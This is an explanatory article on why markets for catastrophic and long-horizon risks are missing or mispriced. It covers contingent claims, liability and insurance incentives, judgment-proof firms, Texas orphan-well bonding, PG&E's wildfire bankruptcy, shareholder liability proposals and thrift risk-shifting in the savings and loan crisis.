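# Missing markets for catastrophic, long-horizon and uninsurable risks

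## What it means for a market in a risk to be missing

In a market for a risk, one party pays another to take over a possible loss. With fire insurance, for example, a household pays a small, certain sum each year, and an insurer bears the cost if the house burns. Similar markets exist for car crashes, shipwrecks and the early death of a breadwinner. For some other dangers, no such market exists, or the price on offer bears little relation to the danger. Economists call a market missing when a trade would benefit both sides but nobody offers it at a workable price. Many missing markets involve tail risks, which are small chances of very large losses.

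People who cannot buy cover against a risk bear losses that others could have borne more easily. A price on a risk also affects its size, because whoever pays that price can save money by taking care.

### Contingent claims and complete markets

The theory starts from the contingent claim, a contract that pays if a stated event happens and pays nothing otherwise. Insurance policies and bets on horses are both contingent claims. The American economist Kenneth Arrow presented the basic model at a Paris colloquium in 1952, and it appeared in English as *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (1964). Arrow imagined a complete list of the ways the future might turn out, which he called states, and a security for each state that pays one unit of money if that state comes about. Any real share, bond or policy is then a bundle of these elementary securities. Arrow proved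 that competitive markets in all of them, together with ordinary markets for goods, can bring about any optimal sharing of risk, meaning one that nobody could rearrange to everyone's advantage.

With 1,000 goods and 500 states, Arrow's scheme needs only 1,500 markets, one for each state and one for each good, whereas trading a separate claim on each good in each state would need 500,000.

If there is a security for each possible state of the world that pays one dollar when that state occurs, every event has a price. Someone who holds one of each will receive one dollar whatever happens, so in this model the prices must add up to one dollar, much as probabilities add up to one. If a factory has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of harm, a claim that pays a dollar if the accident happens would cost about a cent. Cover of $10 million would cost about $100,000,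 which is the expected loss, or the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. The price would be higher if the accident tended to happen in years when everybody else was losing money too, because few sellers could then spare the dollar. A price somewhat above the expected loss is therefore not evidence that the market is failing.

Gerard Debreu, who shares the credit for the model, reached the same result by redefining a good. In his *Economics under uncertainty* (1983), the description of a good includes an event on which delivery depends. For example, a good could be a tonne of cement delivered in Lisbon next June only if an earthquake has struck the city by then. Debreu's version doesn't use probability, so in principle people could trade claims on an event whose odds nobody knows. He admitted that no markets for such goods exist. Townsend, in *On the Optimality of Forward Markets*,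 also noted that economists had often remarked on how few contingent claims people actively trade.

In their introduction to the collection *Incomplete Markets*, Michael Magill and Martine Quinzii discuss why so few markets for contingent claims exist. People have limited time and ability to work out what they would want in every possible future, and they break promises when they gain from it. The buyer of a contingent claim pays today, while the seller promises to pay later, perhaps much later, if a specified event occurs, and so has an incentive to deny that it did. Somebody has to monitor, verify and enforce the promise, and a contract survives only if its benefits exceed those costs. Disasters make this harder because the seller has to be solvent after the event as well as honest.

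Magill and Quinzii also report a 1975 result by Oliver Hart, who constructed an economy with several markets missing in which adding one security leaves everyone worse off. This contradicted economists' assumption that more markets lead to better outcomes. It also means that the absence of a market does not by itself prove that creating it would help.

### How liability and insurance price a danger

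The factory's neighbours do not buy contingent claims from its owner, but strict liability in effect gives each of them a free claim that pays if the accident happens. It requires the owner to pay for harm the factory causes, even if the owner took care. This matters because the neighbours have no contract with the factory through which they could bargain for safety.

Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the standard model. Let *x* be yearly spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm. Society's total cost is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Under strict liability the owner pays for both the care and the harm, so the owner's total cost is the same as society's.

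Suppose a relief valve costs $30,000 a year and halves the annual chance of an accident, to 0.5 percent. The expected loss falls by $50,000 a year, so the owner installs it. A blast wall would cost another $60,000 a year and cut the chance further, to 0.2 percent, but would reduce the expected loss by only $30,000 more. The owner is right to leave it out, because precautions and expected losses together come to $100,000 a year with neither, $80,000 with the valve and $110,000 with both.

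Liability also affects whether the factory runs at all. With the valve in place, the plant is worth keeping open only if it earns at least $80,000 a year above its other costs, enough to cover $30,000 for the valve and $50,000 of expected harm to its neighbours. Under the more common negligence rule, an owner who takes the care that courts require owes nothing for that harm and so counts only the $30,000. A plant that earns $40,000 above its other costs would therefore stay open. Shavell notes that courts mostly keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

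Insurance replaces this uncertain loss with a yearly premium. If the insurer can check whether the valve is installed, it charges $100,000 without it and $50,000 with it, leaving aside its own costs, and the owner makes the same choice as before. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured owner gains nothing by installing the valve. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the owner, but that part may have to be large. An owner who bears the first $2 million of a loss saves an average of only $10,000 a year by installing the valve. An owner who considers only average costs would have to bear the first $6 million before the valve paid for itself.

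Even so, Shavell finds no case for the state to interfere in liability insurance, provided that the injurer pays for the whole harm. That condition fails when the owner does not have $10 million, and also when nobody sues. A victim who has lost $100 will not spend $200 on a lawsuit, even if the threat of one would have prompted a $1 precaution that made the harm very unlikely. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

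*Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides a real premium into expected claims, a safety loading for bad years and estimation errors, and an allowance for expenses. The safety loading can be small when an insurer covers many separate risks. One factory's yearly loss has a standard deviation of about $1 million, ten times its expected loss. An insurer of 1,000 such factories expects ten accidents and $100 million of claims, with a standard deviation of about $31 million, less than a third of the expected claims. This calculation assumes that the accidents are independent. If one design flaw could destroy all 1,000 factories in the same year, the expected loss would not change, but the insurer would need $10 billion on hand.

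There is some evidence that pricing a danger in this way saves lives. American workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and most employers insure against the cost. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on deaths at work. Their estimates imply that the rate of fatal injuries would be more than 20 percent higher without the scheme, so the safety incentive from higher premiums seems to outweigh moral hazard. These estimates are inferred from a statistical model, though, and concern accidents common enough for insurers to have long records of them.

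Writers disagree about how far the finding extends. Writers for the Cato Institute have described insurers as private safety regulators who use their data to identify and reward precautions. Sceptics answer that insurers mostly offset carelessness that the cover itself encouraged. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases on both sides, including insurers who wrote safety codes and paid for research, and insurers who priced too low in order to win business. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, argues that cover can reduce harm only where something had already distorted the incentive to take care and the insurer's efforts more than make up for moral hazard. By that reasoning, insurance has the most scope to reduce harm in catastrophes that strike bystanders, because bystanders are not customers who can punish a careless firm. However, the kind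 of data that Viscusi and Moore used hardly exists for such accidents.

### No market, a dear market and a cheap one

The complaint that a risk has no proper price can refer to any of three conditions. In the simplest, a factory owner asks every insurer for cover and none offers a quote. The owner then either closes the plant or runs it uninsured, in which case there may be no money to compensate the neighbours if it harms them.

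Alternatively, insurers may offer cover, but at a price far above the expected loss. A premium of $130,000 on the factory would be normal once the insurer has added its loadings. At $600,000, six times the expected loss, most owners would refuse to buy, and the result would be much like having no market. There is no sharp line between the two prices. A high premium may reflect the real cost of keeping money ready for a disaster, or it may reflect fear, poor data or weak competition, and it is impossible to tell which from the premium alone.

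A price can also be too low. Suppose the insurer wrongly estimates the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent and charges $10,000. A $30,000 valve that halves the danger would cut the premium by only $5,000, so it seems not to be worth buying, and a plant that ought to close stays open. The same thing happens if the law caps the damages or the owner could never pay them. Nobody complains about a low premium, and policies sell and profits look healthy, so the error is discovered only when an accident happens.

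Experience corrects such errors slowly. A factory with a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident has a 74 percent chance of going thirty years without one, compared with 97 percent for a factory ten times safer. Thirty years without an accident are therefore only weak evidence that a factory is of the safer kind, and an insurer who takes them as proof will undercharge.

### When insurers can offer cover

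In 1982 Baruch Berliner published a set of criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones, and scholars of insurance still use it. Biener and colleagues count nine criteria, including whether the law allows the cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, start from a list of eight and compress it to six:

- Randomness: the loss comes by chance, and the policyholder does not choose when.
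- Assessability: the insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and how large it would be.
- Independence: losses do not strike many policyholders at the same time.
- Bounded maximum loss: the worst case is one that the insurer could pay and survive.
- Economic feasibility: some premium both covers the insurer's costs and attracts buyers.
- Absence of intent and moral hazard: the policyholder neither causes the loss on purpose nor grows careless because of the cover.

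Insurers sometimes cover a risk that does badly on several of Berliner's criteria. Biener and colleagues applied the criteria to cyber risk, using 994 losses from a database that ran from 1971 to 2009. The average and largest losses looked manageable. The problems were scarce data, insurers' limited knowledge of their customers, and the similar design of computer systems, which exposes many firms to the same attack. About 17 percent of the incidents involved losses at more than one firm. American insurers still collected some $1.3 billion a year in cyber premiums, although only around 6 percent of companies had bought a policy. Insurers had coped with the uncertainty by setting high deductibles and low payout limits. The result was a thin market in partial cover, which is probably more common than no market at all when a risk fails the criteria.

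Berliner's criteria look at a risk from the insurer's side of the desk. A factory could satisfy all six and still carry the wrong price, because its owner had little to lose and never asked for cover. Explaining such cases means looking at the injurer and the buyer as well as the insurer. Four obstacles recur:

1. The party at fault cannot pay. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof, and its share of the expected loss stops at what it owns.
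2. The insurer cannot hold the capital. Money that stands ready for a rare year of enormous claims has to earn a return in all the other years, and premiums must supply it.
3. Buyers and sellers underrate the danger. Both sides may then be content with a price that is far too low.
4. The harm falls beyond anyone's horizon. If it will arrive after today's managers, shareholders and voters have gone, those who would gain from a trade may not yet be alive to make it.

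## Oil wells, polluters and liability that stops at bankruptcy

Most of the parties that could cause a very large accident are companies, and under limited liability their shareholders can lose only the money they put in. Someone who pays $10,000 for shares in a chemical company loses at most $10,000, even if one of its plants explodes and the neighbours win a billion dollars in court. The rule also protects parent companies, so a large firm can place a dangerous plant in a small subsidiary and keep the rest of its property out of the victims' reach.

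Bankruptcy law then determines who gets the company's remaining assets. In the United States, a company that files under Chapter 7 sells its assets and closes. Under Chapter 11, it keeps operating while it works out a plan to pay its creditors part of what it owes, and the court cancels the rest. Secured lenders, who hold a claim on particular property, collect first. Accident victims usually share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. A bank can anticipate this and charge a higher interest rate, but a family living beside the plant never chose to give the company credit.

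### What a firm with little to lose spends on safety

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied the standard model of liability to cases where the harm, *h*, exceeds the injurer's assets. A firm with assets *y* treats any judgment above *y* as a judgment for *y*. It therefore chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x + p(x) × min(y, h)*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *min(y, h)* is the smaller of its assets and the harm. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*.

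Suppose a plant could do $400 million of harm, and the yearly chance of an accident is *p(x) = 0.02e^(−x/2)*, where *x* is the firm's yearly spending on care in millions of dollars. The chance is 2 percent if the firm spends nothing, and every further $1.39 million halves it. A firm that could pay for the harm in full minimises the sum of its spending on care and the expected harm, *x + 8e^(−x/2)*. This sum is lowest when *e^(−x/2)* equals one quarter, so the firm spends $2.77 million a year and cuts the risk to 0.5 percent.

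A firm with $50 million minimises *x + e^(−x/2)* instead. Its first dollar of care saves it only 50 cents in expected damages, although it prevents $4 of expected harm, so the firm spends nothing. The same holds for any firm with assets below $100 million. Above that level, care rises with wealth:

| Assets ($ million) | Yearly spending on care ($ million) | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm per year ($ million) | Damages the firm expects to pay per year ($ million) |
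|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2% | 8 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 2% | 8 | 2 |
| 200 | 1.39 | 1% | 4 | 2 |
| 400 or more | 2.77 | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |

The poorest firm also runs plants that ought to close. Even with the best precautions, this plant costs society $4.77 million a year in care and expected harm. If it earns $3 million a year above its other costs, a firm with $400 million in assets shuts it, while a firm with $50 million faces a cost of only $1 million and keeps it open.

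The negligence rule leads to more care, because a firm that spends the $2.77 million courts would require avoids all liability. In this example, every firm with assets above about $147 million would comply. Under strict liability, a firm of that size would spend only $0.77 million on care. As in the factory example, though, a compliant firm ignores the remaining expected harm when deciding whether to operate.

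Such firms also have little reason to insure. Full cover for the firm with $50 million would cost $8 million a year if it took no care, and seven-eighths of that premium would pay for damages the firm could not have paid itself. Shavell proves that a firm that cares only about its average costs buys no cover, and that a firm that dislikes risk buys none until its assets pass a critical level. The trade fails even when an insurer is willing to sell, because most of the benefit would go to the victims, who are not a party to it.

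### Texas drillers before and after bonding

Oil wells are an unusually good test of this theory. When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it so that it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater, and plugging brings in no money. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. Many owners are tiny. A fifth of the operators producing in Texas between 1996 and 2002 took in less than about $27,000 a year. If the owner goes bankrupt or disappears before plugging a well, it becomes an orphan well and the state becomes responsible for the cost.

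A 2001 Texas law required operators to provide financial cover, typically through a surety bond. The operator pays a premium to a surety company, which promises to meet the operator's obligations if the operator does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the premium depends on the operator's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered introduction of the bond requirement in Texas. The rule took effect for each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. During that year, therefore, some firms needed bonds before otherwise similar firms did.

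Many small firms left. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* to the article reports a normal exit rate of around 10 percent a year and an increase of 5 to 7 percentage points due to the rule. In the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left in the year the rule was introduced, compared with 16.5 percent the year before. The rate barely changed among the largest fifth. Exits then fell below their earlier level, so some of the firms may only have left sooner than they otherwise would have. The smallest 80 percent of firms cut output by about 5 percent, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

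Damage fell much more than output. Orphan wells per lease among departing firms, weighted by the number of leases that firms operated, fell by 65 percent, and by 76 percent among the smaller firms. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The blowout figure is the least secure of these, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators and had to use statewide monthly counts. The estimated fall is 51 percent with neighbouring Louisiana as the comparison. The orphan figure is also uncertain, because departing firms could sell their wells to operators that abandoned them later, and sales did rise just before firms had to post bonds. Still, as Shavell's model predicts, the rule changed the behaviour of firms that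 could not have paid for their damage and had little effect on the others.

### The wells that nobody plugs

The United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells and nearly a million that still produce, according to the NBER. Some abandoned wells still have an owner able to pay, so not all are orphans. Official lists include somewhat over 100,000 orphans. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported more than 150,000 inactive wells, of which nearly 8,900 had no established owner. At least eight orphan wells there had burst with brine since October 2024. By May 2026, the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up its orphans had reached a record $202 million, partly because the wells were deeper (Cowan, 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*).

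The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Filling the Hole Part II* (2025) uses a public estimate that closing every existing American well, including those with solvent owners, would cost about $271 billion. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress set aside about $4.7 billion for orphan wells, less than 2 percent of that amount.

Bonds on federal land cover only part of the gap. An operator can cover all its federal wells in one state with a $500,000 bond, the minimum still listed in July 2026 in *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). The Bureau of Land Management, the agency in charge, can ask for more if the operator has a record of violations or if the clean-up looks unusually expensive. At an average clean-up cost of $71,000 per well (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025), the minimum bond pays for seven wells. An operator that abandoned 100 wells with only the minimum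 bond would leave the public a bill of $6.6 million.

Larger companies can avoid clean-up costs by selling old wells to firms that are more likely to go bankrupt. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells change hands especially often and tend to pass to lower-revenue firms. Transferred wells produce similar amounts as before, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Greater efficiency alone therefore does not easily explain the sales, although the wells companies sell may differ from those they keep in ways the data do not capture. Since January 2024, California has required financial cover for the full clean-up cost whenever a low-producing well changes hands. Carbon Tracker, a think tank, says the law has substantially reduced transfers of such wells to lower-producing companies. Texas has instead set deadlines for plugging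 inactive wells, and regulators must start enforcing them in September 2027.

However, plugging every well at once would not make sense. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) examined federal spending in six states and found that cleaning up most wells cost more than it was worth to society. Choosing wells better could have reversed this result. A bond set at the full cost of plugging can therefore overcharge the owner of a well that does little harm, but it still gives them a reason to weigh that cost before drilling.

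### Companies that arrange to be judgment-proof

Shavell took a firm's assets as given, but owners can choose how much to leave within victims' reach. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman describe how owners can finance a company with secured debt, so that lenders are paid before victims, or close it before anyone sues. State law commonly lets claimants pursue a dissolved company's former shareholders for three to five years, but some diseases take much longer to appear. Companies can also divide themselves up or contract out dangerous work. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil.

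In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when changes in liability law made it more attractive to separate dangerous work from valuable assets. The number of small firms grew faster in hazardous industries than broader industrial trends would predict. Hansmann and Kraakman read the result as evidence that avoiding liability motivated a very large proportion of these firms. But a regression on entry rates does not measure motives, and Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries and how many were independent.

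A Supreme Court ruling later allowed a sharper test. The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average of about $43 million per site on the national priority list. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled, or could control, the subsidiary. In 1998, the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* limited this liability to parents that had operated the polluting facility themselves.

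In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions whose courts already used a narrow rule. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, and the comparisons were between plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer production changes that would have reduced pollution, while their output and employment showed no clear change. The extra pollution came mostly from subsidiaries with weak finances, as one would expect if the prospect of insolvency drove the increase.

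Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor at New York University, studied a ruling that worked in the opposite direction. Companies had been able to use bankruptcy to shed some of their duties to clean up polluted land. In 2009 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held in *United States v. Apex Oil* that such a duty survived the company's reorganisation, so creditors stood to lose money if their borrower polluted. NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy* reports that companies operating only in those states cut toxic releases on their own sites by 12 to 30 percent. Many lenders also wrote stricter conditions on toxic waste into their loans. Lenders can thus act as private regulators if the law puts their money at risk.

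Ohlrogge also followed about 350 firms subject to the Clean Water Act into bankruptcy. As the firms approached bankruptcy, their rate of excess pollution rose by 50 percent and their rate of serious violations by 80 percent. Pollution fell once they filed and mostly stayed low. Ohlrogge's explanation is that shareholders control the firm before it files, when they have little left to lose, and creditors with more at stake take over afterwards. Shareholders in that position may also choose riskier projects.

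### PG&E and California's wildfire fund

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern and central California, and for years few people would have doubted that it could pay for an accident. Its equipment started a series of fires in 2017, and in November 2018 one of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. California courts apply a form of strict liability to utilities whose equipment damages property. PG&E estimated that it could owe more than $30 billion, against about $1.4 billion of insurance for the 2018 fire. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in January 2019.

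PG&E left bankruptcy in mid-2020 after settlements of about $25.5 billion. Insurers that had already paid homeowners, and investors who had bought insurers' claims, received $11 billion, and public agencies received $1 billion. A trust for some 70,000 fire victims received $13.5 billion, half of which was to come in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended on the share price of the company responsible for the fires. The trust eventually paid about 70 percent of the approved value of their claims. The old shareholders kept their shares, but the company issued so many new ones that they owned a much smaller part of it.

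California had a practical reason to keep PG&E operating, since millions of people needed its electricity. In July 2019 the state created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, half from utility customers and half from the utilities' shareholders. After a fire caused by a participating utility's equipment, the fund pays eligible claims above the first $1 billion. If regulators find that the utility acted prudently, it repays nothing. Otherwise it must repay the fund, up to a cap if it has a valid safety certificate from the state. The fund gives victims a better chance of being paid and keeps the utility solvent, but it moves part of the loss to customers and other utilities. This creates moral hazard, which the state relies on its safety inspections to limit.

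The Eaton Fire broke out in January 2025, less than six years after California set up the fund, which was designed to last more than a decade. The fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles, and suspicion soon fell on a transmission line belonging to Southern California Edison. By the middle of that year, state officials were warning that this one fire could use up the whole fund. In September the legislature authorised another $18 billion, again half from customers and half from shareholders, to cover later fires. Edison meanwhile set up a programme to pay victims directly, expecting the fund to reimburse it.

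### Should shareholders pay the rest?

One remedy is to extend liability beyond the company's assets to its owners. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed this for torts, the wrongs for which a court can award damages without a contract between the parties. Shareholders would pay whatever damages the company could not, each in proportion to their holding. If a company worth $50 million did $400 million of harm, the holder of 0.1 percent of its shares would lose $50,000 of stock and owe another $350,000. Shareholders would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves by contract.

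The traditional defence of limited liability is that large companies could not otherwise raise money from thousands of strangers. In Akey and Appel's summary of the arguments, investors who can lose only their stake need not watch managers so closely and can safely spread their savings over many companies. Without the rule, an investor might want to know how rich the other shareholders were, because the rest would have to cover for anyone who could not pay. Hansmann and Kraakman's plan removes that last concern, since each shareholder would owe only a fixed share. California likewise made shareholders liable for their share of a company's debts until 1931, and companies there still raised capital, though in an economy with fewer mass accidents and smaller damages claims.

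The defence of limited liability is weaker for parent companies. A parent already monitors its subsidiary and does not need protection to invest in it, so many of the usual benefits disappear. Yet Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries polluted more after the law strengthened parents' protection from their subsidiaries' liabilities. Making parents liable would therefore address some of the best-documented harm without making small savers liable.

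Critics of the 1991 plan mainly questioned whether anyone could enforce it. The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors beyond the reach of American courts. Janet Cooper Alexander, another law professor, argued that state courts' limited power over distant shareholders would block the plan at state level, although Congress might be able to adopt it. Collecting from thousands of holders could also take thousands of lawsuits. Hansmann and Kraakman themselves accept that shareholders could escape through personal bankruptcy, and that the available evidence does not settle whether their rule would be better overall. They argue that the burden of proof should now lie with those who defend limited liability.

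LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, tries to avoid the problem of collection by making only the people who control a company liable for its torts. Whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act would pay, even if the harm came to light later, so they could not escape liability by selling the company. Owners abroad would have to accept the authority of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States. LoPucki cites an estimate that limited liability costs the American economy 20 percent of GDP by shifting risk to others. The studies of wells and waste sites are far too narrow to support such a large estimate, and they don't show how much investment a rule like LoPucki's would discourage.

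### What bonds and compulsory insurance can fix

Bonds and insurance keep limited liability in place but add another party who can pay. A bond suits a cost that is nearly certain and fairly easy to estimate, such as plugging a well, though it covers that cost only up to its face value. It sets money aside while the well still earns income, and it gives the surety a reason to reject operators that look likely to disappear.

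Compulsory insurance can cover accidents that may never happen. In the plant example, full cover makes even the firm with $50 million pay for the expected harm. Care then depends on whether the insurer can check precautions, as with the factory's relief valve. If it can, the firm spends $2.77 million on care and pays a premium of $2 million. If it cannot, the firm spends nothing on care and pays a premium of $8 million. Some plants that should close will then do so, but those that stay open will be less safe than they could be. A firm with $200 million would spend $1.39 million on care without insurance. With insurance but no checks, it spends nothing, and its yearly accident risk doubles from 1 to 2 percent.

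*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that only firms with assets above a set minimum may operate. The rule keeps more of a firm's own money at stake, but it shuts out smaller firms that would have been willing to pay for the harm they were likely to cause. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost millions, although the expected loss is only about $100,000. A firm able to pay $100,000 should perhaps be allowed to run the plant, but a requirement to hold $2 million would exclude it. Direct safety regulation avoids excluding such firms, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and a firm that obeys the rules still pays nothing for the harm that remains.

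The Ohio River Valley Institute proposes funding the closure of old oil wells with a fee on production instead of larger bonds. A national fee would help states such as California, Michigan and Illinois, which have many wells to close and relatively little production left to tax. It would also raise money from companies while they were still solvent. But unless the fee varied with the condition of each company's wells, it would do little to encourage care, because careful and careless operators would pay the same amount per barrel.

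Compulsory cover also works only if someone is willing to provide it. Insurers can hold enough capital for a small driller's spills, and sureties can judge the cost of closing its wells. But PG&E's losses from the 2018 fire were more than twenty times its insurance, and a law requiring it to insure the difference would not have made any insurer willing to sell the policy.

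## Banks, thrifts and shareholders with capped losses and uncapped gains

Limited liability affects what a company invests in as well as how much it spends on safety. Shareholders may favour risky investments because they keep the gains while creditors, accident victims or the state bear part of the losses. Economists call this risk-shifting. Banks are especially prone to it because they borrow most of the money they invest and governments guarantee much of what they borrow.

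### Why a share resembles an option

Suppose a company owes its creditors *D* and its assets turn out to be worth *V*. The creditors are paid first, so the shareholders receive *max(V − D, 0)*, which is whatever is left, or nothing. A call option has the same payoff. Its holder may buy an asset at a fixed price on a later date, and does so only if the asset is then worth more than that price. In the 1970s the economist Robert Merton used this similarity to value corporate debt.

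An option becomes more valuable when the price of the asset is more volatile, because the holder keeps all of a large rise and escapes most of a large fall. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 92, which leaves 8 for the shareholders. If the assets are instead equally likely to be worth 110 or 90, their average value is still 100, but the shareholders get 18 or nothing, an average of 9. With outcomes of 130 or 70, the shareholders' average rises to 19. With outcomes of 105 or 95, it stays at 8 because the bank can pay its debts either way, so volatility helps shareholders only when the bad outcome would leave creditors with a loss.

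Shareholders may therefore prefer an investment that destroys value, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out in 1976. Suppose the bank can follow a safe plan that keeps its assets at 100, or gamble on 120 or 70 at even odds. The gamble is worth 95 on average, 5 less than the safe plan. But the shareholders get 28 or nothing from it, an average of 14, compared with 8 under the safe plan. The creditors get 92 or 70, an average of 81, which is 11 less than under the safe plan.

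One remedy is double liability, under which the shareholders of a failed bank lose their investment and can then owe roughly the same amount again. Here they would owe another 8 if the gamble failed:

| Plan | Shareholders' average | Creditors' average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Gamble, limited liability | 14 | 81 | 95 |
| Gamble, double liability | 10 | 85 | 95 |

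The gamble is now less attractive, but it still gives the shareholders 10, compared with 8 from the safe plan. The extra liability would have to exceed 12, one and a half times their stake, to make them refuse it. More capital would also work. If the bank owed 80 instead of 92, both plans would give the shareholders 20, and if it owed any less, they would choose the safe one.

The temptation to gamble is greatest in a bank that is already insolvent. If its assets are worth 90 and it owes 92, its shareholders have nothing left to lose. Suppose it takes a gamble that will leave the assets worth either 100 or 60, with equal probability. The expected value of the assets falls by 10, but the shareholders gain 4 on average, because they receive 8 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails.

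Ordinary lenders can see this coming and charge more, demand collateral or refuse to lend. Depositors with government insurance have no reason to bother.

### The American savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, mostly at interest rates fixed for many years. When market rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay more for deposits than their old mortgages earned. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, the industry's capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. By then 415 thrifts, with $220 billion in assets, were insolvent.

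A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the federal fund that insured thrift deposits had only $6.3 billion. Regulators kept the thrifts open, hoping that lower interest rates would make them solvent again, and cut the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. New thrifts had twenty years to reach even that level, so an owner could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year. A 1 percent loss on those assets would have been $13 million, more than six times what the owner had put in.

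Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and in 1982 it let thrifts lend developers the full appraised value of a project. Even a failing thrift could now attract as much money as it wanted by offering a slightly higher interest rate. Thrifts' assets grew 56 percent in the three years to the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. The number of examinations fell by a third in the district that included Texas.

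Then property markets in Texas and elsewhere collapsed. Between 1986 and 1995, the authorities closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 failed thrifts, which held $519 billion in assets. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the final cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry the rest. That is about six times the estimate for early 1983, although the two figures are in dollars of different years. Risk-shifting accounts for only part of the increase. The paper also lists regional recessions and the withdrawal in 1986 of tax breaks for commercial property among the causes.

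Differences in ownership help separate these causes. Stock thrifts had shareholders, while mutual thrifts legally belonged to their depositors. A mutual had no shareholders to profit if a gamble succeeded, and its managers could lose their jobs if it failed. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 percent of stock thrifts failed, against 8.1 percent of mutuals, according to figures by the economist Benjamin Esty that Akerlof and Romer (1993) cite in *Looting*.

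Esty (1997) found in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutual thrifts, and that thrifts which switched from mutual to stock ownership moved into riskier assets. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after becoming a stock company. It eventually failed, but paid significant sums to its controlling shareholders.

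Thrifts did not convert at random, though, and owners who wanted to take risks had a reason to seek stock ownership. Mutual managers may also have been too timid, turning down risky loans that were worth making. Simons (1992) found that converted thrifts in New England took greater risks, suffered bigger losses and failed more often than mutuals, even though conversion had left them with plenty of capital. The option model does not easily explain this, since shareholders with a large stake have more to lose.

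Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025) found in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* that twenty years later, under different rules, small mutual thrifts again failed much less often between 2007 and 2013. The difference remained after they allowed for local economic shocks and other features of the thrifts. Mutuals had also increased their risk less during the preceding boom. Construction and land development was the only type of lending in which concentration predicted failure, and it had also done great damage in the 1980s.

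### Owners who profit from bankruptcy

George Akerlof and Paul Romer doubted that gambling could explain the worst failures. An owner who gambles hopes to win, and has reason to check borrowers because every bad loan reduces the winnings. But many of the failed thrifts kept poor loan records, and some did not make borrowers fill in an application.

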